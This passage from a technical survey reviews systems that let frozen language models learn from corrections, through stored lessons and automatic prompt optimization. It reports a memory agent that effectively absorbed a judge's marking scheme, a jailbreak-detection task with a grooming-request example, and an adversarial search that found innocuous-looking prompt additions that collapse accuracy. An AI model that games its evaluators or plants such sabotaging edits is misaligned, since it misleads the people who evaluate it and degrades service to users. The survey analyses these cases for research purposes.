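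For the ethical judgments, GPT-3 read a short description of a situation, decided whether the behavior was good, okay or bad, and stated which moral consideration applied. The wording of a situation was a poor guide to which correction it needed. For example, filling in a false time sheet and telling your parents you are studying when you are at a party both involve lying to authority, but the two descriptions share almost no words.

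A standard embedding retriever raised the score on the free-text version from 34.4 to only 38.5 percent. The researchers then trained a second model to draft the clarification that a new situation would probably need, and searched the stored clarifications for the one closest to the draft. This raised the score to 45.2 percent, so the better retriever accounts for 6.7 of the 10.8 points gained. The better retriever also needed training data, even though GPT-3 itself stayed frozen.

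The researchers examined a sample of free-text cases in which GPT-3's statement did not match the reference. About 30 percent were harmless paraphrases. In 50 percent, GPT-3's statement focused on an unimportant part of the situation, and bad retrieval caused 30 percent of these. Another 18 percent of the sample came from retrieving irrelevant feedback. In total, retrieval caused about a third of the mismatches. In one of these, someone feels great after seeing on Instagram that a former girlfriend is less pretty than she used to be. The system retrieved feedback about looking at someone's social media, and GPT-3 labeled the behavior good. The reference label was bad, because the question was about judging people by their looks.

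### Correcting an output or a belief

FBNet, a related system that preceded MemPrompt, corrected a model's finished output. In *Learning to Repair*, Tandon, Madaan and colleagues (2021) started with a frozen model that wrote the steps for everyday goals. Its plan for seeing an alligator at the zoo allowed driving and getting into the car to happen in either order. The user responded with a general principle, "Get in a car before driving", and a second model, trained on 843 examples, turned this into a specific edit to the plan.

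The corrector produced exactly the expected edit 38 percent of the time when it received feedback written for the plan it was correcting, compared with 3.5 percent for a version that received no feedback. Stored feedback from earlier plans helped less. On 72 plans adapted from earlier ones, for example by replacing a bus with a train, it raised the rate from 6.9 to 16.7 percent, or about seven more plans. When the feedback belonged to an unrelated plan, the rate was 3 percent, no better than with no feedback.

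In *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems*, Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark (2022) had users correct the beliefs behind an answer. Their system, TeachMe, supports each answer with a short chain of statements, and keeps only statements that the model classifies as true when prompted with each one separately. When a user asks whether a magnet can attract a penny, TeachMe answers yes, because magnets attract magnetic metals and a penny is made of magnetic metal. The user replies that pennies are made of copper. TeachMe tries again and reveals another false belief, that magnets attract copper. After the user rejects that too, TeachMe answers correctly. It stores both corrections in memory, and the one about copper later helps it answer a question about a copper pan.

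The chain of statements helps the user find a correction that is general enough to reuse. Replying "No, it can't" would fix only the question about the penny, whereas a fact about copper also applies to pans. To find out whether people could teach the system this way, the researchers asked eight colleagues to correct it on five questions, which took them 19 minutes on average. Accuracy on 26 other questions rose from 38 to 55 percent. The researchers had chosen these questions because they depended on the same five facts, so the experiment shows that a fact someone has taught can help with a new question that depends on it.

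Across the eight users, 41 of the 208 test answers changed from wrong to right and 7 changed from right to wrong. Teaching corrected about 32 percent of the wrong answers and made about 9 percent of the right ones wrong. One of those 7 answers was to a question about which animal uses gills to breathe in water. Before teaching, TeachMe correctly chose salmon over penguins. After teaching, it retrieved the irrelevant fact that animals can use magnetic patterns to navigate, which changed its answer to penguins.

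### From users' words to written lessons

MemPrompt saves what the user typed. Many newer systems instead have the model write a lesson from the feedback. A lesson can leave out incidental details of the original exchange and combine several corrections, but the model may draw the wrong lesson. In *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool*, Gallego (2026) tested whether saved lessons could replace the critiques used in self-refinement, which a model has to generate again for every task.

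The memory is a folder of text files. The model is instructed to check the folder before writing anything and to take notes there after receiving feedback. The model lists the file names, opens the files that look relevant and writes its response. The system doesn't use embeddings, so retrieval depends on whether the model gave its notes informative names. Gallego expects retrieval to become difficult with thousands of files.

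Gallego tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro on five categories of writing task, with three tasks in a row from each category. Another model judged the responses against a scoring guide. The memory agent could not see the guide, but after each task it received the judge's critique and updated its notes. A second version had no memory but used the scoring guide to draft, criticize and rewrite every response. The memory agents at first performed at the level of the unaided models, and after two rounds of feedback they matched or exceeded the self-critique version. For Claude, the memory agent's average cost per task stayed much closer to the cost of writing a single draft than the self-critique version's did.

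In a longer run, Claude worked through 12 tasks from mixed categories and accumulated eight files. On the final tasks in each category, it scored 0.78 out of 1, compared with 0.52 for a version with no memory or feedback.

The size of these gains depends heavily on the scoring guides. One guide gives high marks to invented words and broken syntax, and low marks to correct, conventional prose. A model would not guess these criteria from a request for a film review. After a score of 0 out of 10, the model wrote in its notes that it must not write traditional reviews, and a later attempt scored 9.2. Some of the saved files list the guide's criteria and their weights, so the memory gave the model much of the marking scheme that the judge would use again. This would suit a user with fixed and unusual tastes, but it is weak evidence that lessons make a model better at work whose standards it has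 already learned. The experiment was also small, with 15 tasks per model.

Rewriting the notes also risks erasing one person's correction with another's. When new feedback contradicts an old note, the model updates the note to match, for example by replacing advice to avoid experimental language with advice to embrace it. This works when one person has changed their mind, but not when two people with different tastes share the folder.

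### Learning on the Job

Tablan and colleagues ran a larger test of written lessons in their bank experiment. The tasks come from the benchmark in *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), in which an agent talks to a simulated customer, searches about 700 linked policy documents and changes the customer's accounts. The best published models succeed only about 40 percent of the time, even with the essential documents in the prompt. The agent without memory could search the same documents as the others, so the comparison measures what memory adds to ordinary document search.

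During a conversation, the agent can search its memory but cannot change it. If the agent tries to save something, the program acknowledges the request and discards the text. This keeps the agent from storing a mistake it is confident about before anything has checked it. After the conversation, the agent learns whether it succeeded and writes a rule in a fixed form, such as "WHEN a customer wants a cash-back card and refuses any annual fee, THEN apply for [exact card name]".

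The two kinds of feedback lead to different rules:

- With only a verdict, the agent records the decisive action after a success and what to avoid after a failure.
- With corrections, a failed agent also receives the right sequence of actions and a comparison with what it did. It must copy the tool names, product names and amounts exactly, and a program rejects the rule if any are missing.

The WHEN part has to describe something a later agent could observe, such as what the customer insisted on. If an existing rule covers a similar-looking situation that calls for a different action, the agent merges the old and new rules into one with a branch for each case.

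Each agent attempted all 97 tasks once before starting on the second round, and completed four rounds in total. The published record of every attempt gives the following results:

| Model and feedback | Success over four rounds | First round | Fourth round | Hold rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6.4% | 6 of 97 | 7 of 97 | 0.61 |
| Mistral Large, verdicts | 10.3% | 5 of 97 | 14 of 97 | 0.88 |
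| Mistral Large, corrections | 17.0% | 9 of 97 | 23 of 97 | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 24.8% | 22 of 97 | 24 of 97 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, corrections | 39.7% | 26 of 97 | 48 of 97 | 0.83 |

The agents with and without memory did about equally well in the first round, so the memory agents' extra instructions, which included a reminder to check their rules before acting, cannot explain much of the difference that appeared later. Corrections raised Mistral's success rate by 10.6 points (95 percent confidence interval 5.7 to 15.7), while verdicts alone raised it by 3.9 points (0.8 to 7.2). Claude gained 14.9 points from corrections, so memory can also help stronger models.

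The hold rate, the chance that an agent passes a task again after passing it once, has to be compared with a background rate, because even an agent with no memory repeats some of its successes, which are concentrated on tasks it finds easy. For Mistral, the background rate was 0.61, and the agent with corrections reached only 0.65. So Mistral solved many new tasks with corrections but often failed them in the next round, possibly in part because these tasks were harder and the agent could not always carry out the solution even when given the rule. Claude's hold rate of 0.83 was more clearly above its background rate of 0.70.

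Tablan and colleagues also tested whether the rules hurt Mistral's performance on tasks it could already solve. Of the 13 tasks it had solved at least once without memory, it solved 11 with rules learned from verdicts and 10 with rules learned from corrections. These losses could be due to chance.

When the two models exchanged stores, each could read but not change the rules the other had learned from corrections. Mistral succeeded in 28.9 percent of its attempts with Claude's store, better than the 23.7 percent it achieved with its own rules even in its fourth round. Claude improved less with Mistral's store, from 24.8 to 31.4 percent.

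Much of the difference between the two directions comes from how many tasks each model had solved. While building its store, Claude solved 49 tasks that Mistral never solved alone. With Claude's rules, Mistral succeeded in 31 percent of its attempts at them. Mistral solved only seven tasks that Claude never solved alone, and with Mistral's rules Claude succeeded in 9 of its 28 attempts at those (32 percent). The rates are similar, but seven tasks are too few to show that the rules transfer equally well both ways.

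All of these figures come from researchers testing their own company's memory system, Spark, though they have released the data and the test program. They tested two models on one type of work and ran each condition once, so the confidence intervals reflect the choice of tasks and not how much a second run might differ. The experiment never included a mistaken correction. One would have entered the store under the title "VERIFIED RULE", which later agents are instructed not to contradict.

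### Lessons or stored answers?

A more serious doubt is that, because the tasks repeat, the store may simply hold their answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that the agent never sees a task number or the customer's hidden instructions, so it has to recognize the situation from a new conversation, in which the simulated customer may say different things. They also argue that the rules must contain general knowledge about the tasks, because they transfer successfully between models.

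The argument from transfer is weak because the program requires the rules to contain the correct actions word for word, and such an answer key is just as useful to another reader. The order of the tasks gives a better test. By the end of the first round, the store held rules from most of the other tasks. If those rules had helped with unfamiliar tasks, the memory agents should have pulled ahead during that round. They led by three tasks for Mistral and four for Claude, differences that chance could explain. Tablan and colleagues suggest that each task depends on its own rule, so lessons from one are of little use in another. If so, the benchmark could not have shown general learning even if the system was capable of it.

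However, looking up an answer was clearly not easy. Mistral failed 88 tasks in the first round and received the correct actions for each, so its store should have contained a solution to nearly every task. It still failed 74 of the 97 tasks in the fourth round. Claude failed more than two thirds of its attempts when reading the same store. The agent had to notice which rule applied, avoid applying similar-looking ones, and carry out the actions correctly during a live conversation.

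The store is in effect a set of answers filed by situation. This is valuable for a help desk that receives the same requests every week, which is the use Tablan and colleagues have in mind.

*Hippo* (2026) describes how including a task's answer in a lesson can cause failures on later tasks. An agent had to find code repositories that a user had contributed to and that had more than 100 stars. There were none, so the correct answer was "N/A". The model that wrote the lesson could see this answer and advised returning "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold. When the lesson was retrieved for three related tasks, the agent answered "N/A" to all of them, although matching repositories existed, and failed all eight attempts at each.

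In a later version, the lesson writer could not see the answer, and the system filtered out lucky successes. The new lesson explained how to open the user's projects, sort them by stars and check the counts. The agent then succeeded in all eight attempts at each of the three tasks. Both changes were made together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. But the comparison suggests that when a system learns from corrections, its lessons should record how to find the answer, and leave out the answer itself unless it will be the same next time.

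### When retrieval goes wrong

Dalvi Mishra and colleagues examined 50 of TeachMe's failures. In 54 percent, the needed fact was in the store, but the keyword search did not include it among its five results. In 24 percent, nobody had taught the fact. In the remaining 22 percent, the system found the fact but reasoned badly or chose another answer. Accuracy also sometimes dipped as the memory grew, because the search returned distracting facts.

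*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents use their memories appropriately, for example when a memory conflicts with new evidence. Across three memory systems, 61 to 62 percent of the errors happened after the agent had retrieved the right memory. But on the tasks where memory and evidence conflicted, almost all of two systems' failures happened because they had not retrieved what they needed. The benchmark is designed to provoke misuse, so these proportions would not hold for ordinary requests.

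An agent can do worse with a false lesson than without it. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) selected cases from a set of retail tasks where the search had returned a lesson that people had confirmed to be false. The agent succeeded in 40 percent of runs with the false lesson, 55 percent with it removed and 65 percent with its error corrected. The other retrieved lessons were the same in all three conditions.

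These figures permit a rough estimate of how reliable a retrieved lesson has to be. A false lesson cost 15 points compared with having no lesson, and a true one added 10. If the lesson is true with probability p, retrieving it helps on average only when

10p > 15(1 − p),

so p has to be above 0.6. The exact number should not be taken far, because there were only 60 runs per condition and the cases were unusual. But a system that always adds its best match, however poor, can easily fall on the wrong side of such a line.

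Screening lessons before saving them is one defense against storing incorrect ones. *Beyond Self-Reflection* started with a pool of candidate lessons, 80 percent of which were correct, and kept only those that passed two checks. This raised the correct share to 96.5 percent but also discarded 18 percent of the correct ones.

Screening cannot help when a lesson is true but does not apply. Suppose a database query should find people aged at least 18, but the model writes "age > 18", which leaves out 18-year-olds. The correction is to write "age >= 18". If the next request is for people strictly above 18, applying the old correction will introduce an error. The two requests are worded almost identically, so a similarity threshold like MemPrompt's would probably let the correction through.

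*COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) uses this example to explain why each stored correction should come with a condition. After a failure, the system tries up to four small changes to the failed action, checking each with a program such as a proof checker or a set of software tests. It saves a change that works better, along with the condition that made it appropriate. For a new task, the system discards corrections whose conditions do not fit and ranks the rest. A small trained selector then gives the frozen model one of the top three, or none.

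Pu and colleagues tested this on look-alike tasks, which resembled earlier ones but made the old correction wrong. Their memory system made the outcome worse in 11.8 percent of cases, compared with 27.6 percent for ReasoningBank, a system that stores general strategies. When they removed the conditions from the records, the figure rose to 34.2 percent. They also shuffled the records, so that corrections valid for their original tasks were offered at the wrong decisions. Correctly matched records had raised the scores of two types of agent by 18.5 and 8.2 points, but with shuffled records both agents scored about a point lower than with no retrieval.

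The corrections in this experiment came from automatic tests, which can show that a change worked in a particular case. A person who types "use >= here" usually doesn't say when the advice stops applying, so the system has to infer the condition or ask for it.

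## Rewriting a shared prompt from accumulated feedback

A correction memory can fail to retrieve a relevant correction, or it can apply one to the wrong request. A developer can avoid retrieval by writing the correction into the shared prompt, but each edit then affects every request, including those the model already handled well. An edit therefore has to be tested on more than the complaint that led to it. In prompt optimization, a program collects failures from many outputs, has a model rewrite the prompt, and tests each new version on other cases.

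### The basic loop

Most prompt optimizers follow roughly the same steps:

1. Run the frozen model with the current prompt on a batch of cases, and score the outputs.
2. Collect the failures.
3. Give a model the prompt and the failures, and ask it to describe what is wrong with the prompt.
4. Ask it for one or more edited prompts that would fix the problem.
5. Score these candidates on cases that the model did not see while writing them.
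6. Keep the best prompt and return to step 1, until the budget runs out.

Step 5 is important because this loop improves the instructions behind all later answers, not just one answer as self-refinement does. It is also difficult because scores on small samples are noisy. If a prompt succeeds on 60 percent of all the cases it might be used for, its score on a random sample of 20 has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20), or about 11 percentage points, so a candidate that is really 5 points better will often score lower.

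The highest-scoring of many candidate prompts usually also got its score partly by luck, so the score is too high. A developer therefore needs a separate set of cases that wasn't used to choose the prompt. *CALICO* (2026), a system for labeling text, scores the original and the optimized prompt on such a set exactly once. It also checks that no validation or test example appears word for word in the final prompt.

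### Textual gradients

Pryzant, Iter and colleagues built an early version of this loop, called ProTeGi, and described it in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (2023). They called the criticism written in step 3 a "gradient", after the quantity that guides the training of neural networks. They started with prompts that engineers had written in one quick pass, such as "Is the following text hate speech?"

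In each of six rounds, the program ran every surviving prompt on 64 training examples and sorted the errors into groups of four. For each group, GPT-3.5 gave four reasons why the prompt could have failed, rewrote the prompt once for each reason, and paraphrased each rewrite twice. The program kept up to four prompts for the next round, a method called beam search.

Testing every candidate on every example would have cost too much, so ProTeGi spent more of its tests on promising or little-tested prompts. One of its rules picks the prompt p with the highest value of

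Q(p) + c √(log t / N(p)),

where Q(p) is the prompt's average score so far, N(p) is the number of tests it has had, t counts the rounds of testing and c sets how much to favor little-tested prompts. On one task, this rule led to a final score of 0.85, compared with 0.77 when every candidate got the same number of tests.

The four tasks were detecting hate speech, false statements, Arabic sarcasm and jailbreak attacks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety rules. ProTeGi scored 15.3 percent higher on average than the starting prompts, and 3.9 percent higher than a search that only reworded prompts. Scores peaked after about three rounds.

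Some of the edits were clearly bad. For example, the prompt for detecting jailbreaks had missed a message that asked for common child grooming techniques "for my school project". The model criticized the prompt for focusing too narrowly on jailbreak attacks and rewrote it to ask whether a message was related to child grooming, which is a different task. The loop relies on scoring to eliminate edits like this.

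Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, extended the analogy to systems with several steps. Suppose one model call answers a question and a second evaluates the answer. TextGrad first asks a model how the answer should change to earn a better evaluation. It then passes on that advice and asks how the prompt should change to produce a better answer. The procedure imitates the chain rule of calculus,

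∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂y)(∂y/∂θ),

where θ is the prompt, y the answer and L the loss, a measure of error. In TextGrad, written advice takes the place of the derivatives.

GPT-4o wrote the advice for prompts used by the weaker GPT-3.5. After 12 rounds with three examples each, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 77.8 to 91.9 percent on counting objects and from 72.9 to 81.1 percent on grade-school mathematics. A competing method that added eight worked examples to the prompt reached 84.9 percent on counting and 81.1 percent on mathematics.

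### Where the analogy fails

The analogy captures something useful. Written criticism suggests a direction for the next edit, which random rewording does not, and a program can pass it back through several steps or combine it across a batch. But a real gradient comes with a guarantee. If L is a smooth function of numerical parameters θ, and θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ) for a small step size α, then

L(θ′) ≈ L(θ) − α‖∇L(θ)‖².

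In gradient descent, the first-order change in the loss is negative unless the gradient is zero, so a small enough step always reduces the loss. A prompt has no derivative and no equivalent of a small step, because changing one word can change the output completely. The criticism used to rewrite a prompt is a model's guess about what went wrong, and following it may make the prompt worse. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call their textual gradients a metaphor, and their program adopts a new prompt only if it scores better on validation cases.

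Unlike a numerical gradient, which has a component for every parameter, a written criticism may not identify which words to change. *Local Prompt Optimization* (2025) adds a step in which the model marks the passages to edit before rewriting them.

In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether criticism works like a gradient. If it did, feedback based on wrong answers should teach the model the wrong thing. They optimized prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles about liars, and arithmetic with invented operators. Deliberately wrong reference answers did not significantly reduce accuracy on any of the three. The prompt did not overfit even after 100 rounds on the same 30 examples, whether the answers were right or wrong.

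Melcer and colleagues think that most edits added general advice, such as to reason step by step, and few drew on any particular question. Asking the model to improve the prompt without showing it any examples significantly raised accuracy on two of the three tasks, which supports this view, but feedback from examples usually helped more. The study used only one model, and most of the tests with validation had five runs per condition, too few to detect moderate effects.

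A rewritten prompt can score higher without containing the lesson someone meant to teach. In the liar puzzles, the right answer is occasionally "unknown", but the model gave that answer too often. A second model, acting as critic, wrongly stated that one puzzle had a definite solution. The optimizer then wrote an instruction saying that such puzzles always have definite answers. This is false, but it raised the score because "unknown" was usually wrong. The instruction would also override the correction of anyone who had pointed out a puzzle with no definite answer.

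### GEPA

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, gave the model more information about each failure and changed how the program decides which prompts to develop. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, can optimize a system with several prompts, such as one that writes a search query, reads the result, writes a second query and then answers. It works as follows:

1. The program divides the training cases into a feedback set and a selection set. It starts a pool with the original system, which it scores on every selection case.
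2. It picks a system from the pool and chooses one of that system's prompts, taking them in rotation.
3. It runs the system on a small batch from the feedback set and saves the execution trace, which includes the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. It also saves any text from the evaluator, such as a compiler's error messages.
4. A model reads the prompt, the traces, the scores and the evaluator's text. It works out which instructions contributed to the failures and writes a new version of the prompt, called a mutation.
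5. The program runs the new version on the same batch and discards it unless the score has improved.
6. A version that passes joins the pool, and the program scores it on every selection case.
7. When the budget runs out, the program returns the system with the highest average on the selection set.

One of the starting prompts told the model only to write a second search query from the question and a summary of the first result. The optimized prompt explained that the first search often covers only part of the question, and that the second should look for what is missing. For example, if the first result gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

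The choice in step 2 uses a Pareto front, which contains the prompts that no other prompt beats across the board. Suppose a system has one prompt, and the pool holds three versions of it with these results:

| Prompt | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | solved | solved | failed | 0.67 |
| B | failed | failed | solved | 0.33 |
| C | solved | failed | failed | 0.33 |

An optimizer that always revises the prompt with the highest average score will choose A. It will discard B, along with whatever instruction solved case 3, and will have to find that instruction again as it revises A.

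GEPA instead lists the prompts that score best on each case. A and C tie on case 1, A leads on case 2 and B leads on case 3. It drops C because A does at least as well on every case and better on case 2. It then picks randomly between A and B in proportion to the number of cases on which each scores best, so A has a two-thirds chance and B one third. When it picks B, a mutation may add what B needs for cases 1 and 2 while keeping the instruction that solves case 3.

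This protects B only during the search. The program still picks the final prompt by average score, so B's lesson reaches users only if one of its descendants does well overall. B may also have solved case 3 by luck, since the program runs each prompt only once on each selection case. Even so, the rule raised the average score by 12.4 points on four tasks with the small open model Qwen3 8B. Always developing the best prompt raised it by 6.1 points, and a beam search like ProTeGi's raised it by 5.1.

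### GEPA against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA mainly with GRPO and MIPROv2. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights. It samples several answers to the same problem and makes those with above-average scores more likely. It learns only from the scores, while GEPA also uses the text of each attempt. MIPROv2 is an earlier prompt optimizer that searches for good combinations of instructions and worked examples.

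HotpotQA and HoVer require a system to combine information from several documents. IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions about its output, and PUPA tests whether it can use an outside model without revealing private information. The other two tasks are sets of mathematics problems. The results for Qwen3 8B were:

| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA's trial runs |
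|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GRPO had 24,000 trial runs on each task. GEPA scored higher on five of the six tasks and by 5.9 points on average, but GRPO scored 6 points higher on AIME-2025. GEPA often found its best prompt long before its budget ran out. On IFBench, it found its best prompt after 678 runs, about one thirty-fifth of GRPO's total. GEPA used most of its runs to score candidate prompts, and those runs produced no feedback.

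On GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA raised the average score from 53.0 to 65.2, compared with 58.7 for MIPROv2 and 59.1 for TextGrad. Prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9.0 points. An optional step that combines prompts from two lines of revision raised GPT-4.1 mini's average to 66.4 but lowered Qwen3's from 54.9 to 52.4.

These results show that GEPA learns more from a few thousand runs, but not that it would beat reinforcement learning that used many more runs. Agrawal and colleagues note that other projects have used GRPO with hundreds of thousands of runs.

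They also ran the search in reverse to find additions to a prompt that would make the model fail. The resulting prompt still stated the task and the answer format correctly, but it also mentioned that honey never spoils and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. With this prompt, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76 to 10 percent, mostly because the model ended its responses with the literal placeholder from the format instruction instead of an answer. Adding harmless-looking sentences to a shared prompt can therefore greatly reduce accuracy, and people can't reliably detect this by reading the edit without testing it.

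### Why some tasks resist optimization

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, found that GEPA improved a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model on IFBench but not on AIME. They explain this by splitting the variation in candidate prompts' scores into real differences between the prompts, which the optimizer has to detect, and noise from the model giving different answers to the same prompt.

If the model gives M answers to each of K cases and succeeds with probability p, the noise in a prompt's average score has variance p(1 − p)/(KM). Adding cases reduces this noise, but it can also reduce the real differences between prompts. A prompt that helps with one mathematics problem may hurt with another, and these effects cancel when averaged over many problems. On IFBench, a good prompt tended to help with most cases, so the differences remained visible.

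Gao and colleagues addressed this by optimizing on only the two AIME problems where candidate prompts differed most. The resulting prompt also helped on other reasoning tests and outperformed GEPA's. Using so few cases makes sense for practice problems, but it is less attractive when each case is a correction that someone wants the system to follow, because the optimizer would ignore most of the corrections.

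### Adding items instead of rewriting

Repeated rewriting can also erase lessons by accident. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, give an example from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated apps such as email. An agent had accumulated 18,282 tokens of notes and reached 66.7 percent accuracy. At the next step, the model rewrote the notes in 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent the agent had scored without any notes. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. This single case from one memory system does not show how often such collapses happen.

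ACE stores the context as a list of short items, each with an identifier and counts of how often it has helped or done harm. One model, the Generator, attempts a task and reports which items were useful or misleading. A second, the Reflector, draws lessons from the attempt. A third, the Curator, turns the lessons into new items, and an ordinary program adds them to the list. No model rewrites the whole list, so adding a lesson cannot cause existing ones to be lost in a summary.

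The list still needs maintenance, so ACE removes near-duplicates by comparing embeddings. This could merge two corrections that have similar wording but apply under different conditions. The counts also depend on the model's own report of which items it used, and that report can be wrong.

With DeepSeek-V3.1 in all three roles, ACE raised the average AppWorld score from 42.4 to 59.4, while GEPA raised it to 46.4. ACE used 357 trial runs and GEPA used 1,434. A version of ACE without the Reflector or repeated passes over the training tasks still scored 55.1, so those two features account for only 4.3 of the 17 points gained. On two financial tasks, ACE raised the average from 69.1 to 81.9, while GEPA reached 72.5.

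ACE depends on good feedback. On AppWorld it scored 57.2 even without reference answers, because the agent could see whether its code had worked. Labeling terms in financial documents offers no such signal, so ACE can keep bad lessons along with good ones. When it learned that task as it went along, without reference answers, its accuracy fell from 70.7 to 67.3 percent.

Rewriting lets a model remove old mistakes. *LLM-as-RNN* rewrites a memory of limited length after every prediction, using the true outcome as feedback. With Gemma 3 27B, it predicted a patient's next primary diagnosis correctly 64.3 percent of the time, compared with 49.7 percent for a version that only added summaries of past visits. ACE can also change individual items without rewriting everything.

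The best prompt length also varies. GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's and performed better, while ACE does well with long lists. Zhang and colleagues suggest that detailed lists suit work with many tools or specialized rules, and that tasks like HotpotQA may need only brief instructions. Long prompts cost less when the provider can reuse its processing of unchanged text. In a test with GPT-5.1, such reuse covered 91.8 percent of ACE's input tokens.

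### Keeping updates stable

*STEVE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) traces much of the instability in textual-gradient methods to two causes. The first is criticism of answers that were already right. In one example, a prompt for counting objects started at 74.1 percent accuracy. An edit based on a wrong answer raised this to 88.9 percent, while an edit based on a right answer lowered it to 38.5 percent. Xu and colleagues suggest that the right answer contained no useful lesson for the critic, so its advice was effectively random.

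The second cause is too much attention to difficult cases. As the optimizer kept revising the prompt to fix failures, the prompt grew to more than 1,000 tokens and its accuracy fell from 88.9 to 73.2 percent by the twelfth round. An instruction to list and categorize every object may help with a complicated count but interferes with a simple one, such as how many apples there are.

STEVE therefore writes criticism only for failed cases, and tests each edit for damage elsewhere. Before it starts, it sets aside training cases that the original prompt got right. In each round it scores three candidate prompts on four failed cases and on 20 of those set aside, using the formula

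score = I − λ max(0, R), with λ = 1.5 + 0.1t.

I is the gain in accuracy on the failed cases, R is the loss on the other cases, and t is the number of rounds completed. The program adopts the best candidate only if its score is above zero.

Suppose a candidate fixes one of the four failures and breaks two of the 20 other cases, so that I = 0.25 and R = 0.10. In the first round λ is 1.5, the score is 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10, and the program can accept the edit. After ten rounds λ is 2.5, the score is zero, and the program rejects the same edit. Self-refinement has the same trade-off between repairs and breakages, but here the score explicitly penalizes each breakage, and the penalty grows over the rounds.

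The protection covers only cases that the original prompt got right. If an early edit fixes a case that the original prompt got wrong, a later edit can undo the fix without penalty, although the case may then come up for repair again. Also, with only 20 test cases, a single changed answer moves R by 5 points, so chance can decide whether an edit passes.

Across ten benchmarks and three models that wrote the edits, STEVE raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by more than 15 points on average. Xu and colleagues then repeated the comparison with newer models, using GPT-5.4 to write prompts for GPT-5.4 mini:

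| Task | Starting prompt | ProTeGi | TextGrad | STEVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 18.0% | 20.0% | 44.0% | 52.0% |
| Identifying shapes | 24.0% | 32.0% | 34.0% | 44.0% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 98.0% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.3% |
| Data-science code | 27.5% | 32.1% | 32.0% | 32.5% |

STEVE had a clear lead on the first two tasks. Its lead in mathematics was about one question out of 1,009, and its lead over ProTeGi in coding was about three problems out of 800. The main comparisons did not include GEPA or ACE.

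Removing the test for damage lowered GPT-3.5's score on counting objects from 95.7 to 92.2 percent. Using criticism of right answers as well as wrong ones lowered it to 87.1 percent. But that version's scores on all three tasks are identical to TextGrad's, so it may also have lacked the test for damage. If so, the experiment does not isolate the benefit of learning only from failures.

### When the feedback comes from people

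None of these optimizers learned from users' comments. ProTeGi, GEPA and STEVE used reference labels or automatic evaluators, and models wrote the criticism. TextGrad mostly compared answers with a key, and ACE used reference answers or the results of running code. Pryzant and colleagues mention users' comments as a possible source of scores, and Agrawal and colleagues suggest adding human explanations to GEPA's feedback, but neither team tested its idea.

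He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, did use human input, to revise a codebook for labeling what tutors do in transcripts of their sessions. A codebook is a shared prompt in this setting, since it defines each label and explains when to use it. Two experts had written a first version and then spent six months improving it in weekly meetings. He and colleagues returned to the first version and had six models use it to label 6,595 utterances. They then looked for the utterances on which the models disagreed most, measured by

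D = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n,

where n is the number of models, p is the share of models choosing a given label, and the sum runs over the labels chosen. D is 0 if all six models agree, 0.39 if they split three against three, and 1 if they all choose different labels. He and colleagues treated strong disagreement as a sign that the codebook was unclear.

A model revised the codebook using the experts' input on these cases. When the experts labeled the difficult utterances and explained their reasons, models using the revised codebook matched the experts' agreed labels 64.9 percent of the time. When the experts answered general questions about the rules, the best result was 60.5 percent. Models using the codebook from the six months of meetings matched 57.8 percent of the labels. The experts needed only a few hours to give their input, but they already knew the task. Experts at the start of a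 project might explain their decisions less well.

He and colleagues also tried two automatic optimizers without reference labels. Both produced codebooks that did worse than the first version. Experts had to debate the distinctions between labels for this task, and a model's own judgment was a poor substitute for theirs.

Many comments from ordinary users, like the earlier request for a vegan recipe, apply only to the person who made them and should not go into a shared prompt.

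Scoring the candidates is also harder without reference answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a model judge often fails to prefer the revision that fixes the reported fault. An optimizer that relied on such a judge could therefore reject edits that carry out users' corrections.

Better measurement cannot resolve disagreements about what the model should do. Suppose that in the earlier example, cases 1 and 2 come from users who want short answers and case 3 from one who wants full explanations. Choosing the prompt with the best average score favors the majority. A Pareto front keeps the minority's prompt during the search, but no prompt can satisfy everyone unless the context shows who is asking. If it does, the prompt can include a rule for each group, or the system can keep their preferences in separate memories.

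One response to disagreement is to treat it as noise. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), which trains a model's weights, gives less weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators disagree. A prompt optimizer could do the same. This makes sense when some annotators have made mistakes, but when the disagreement is real, it discounts the cases that someone needs to decide.

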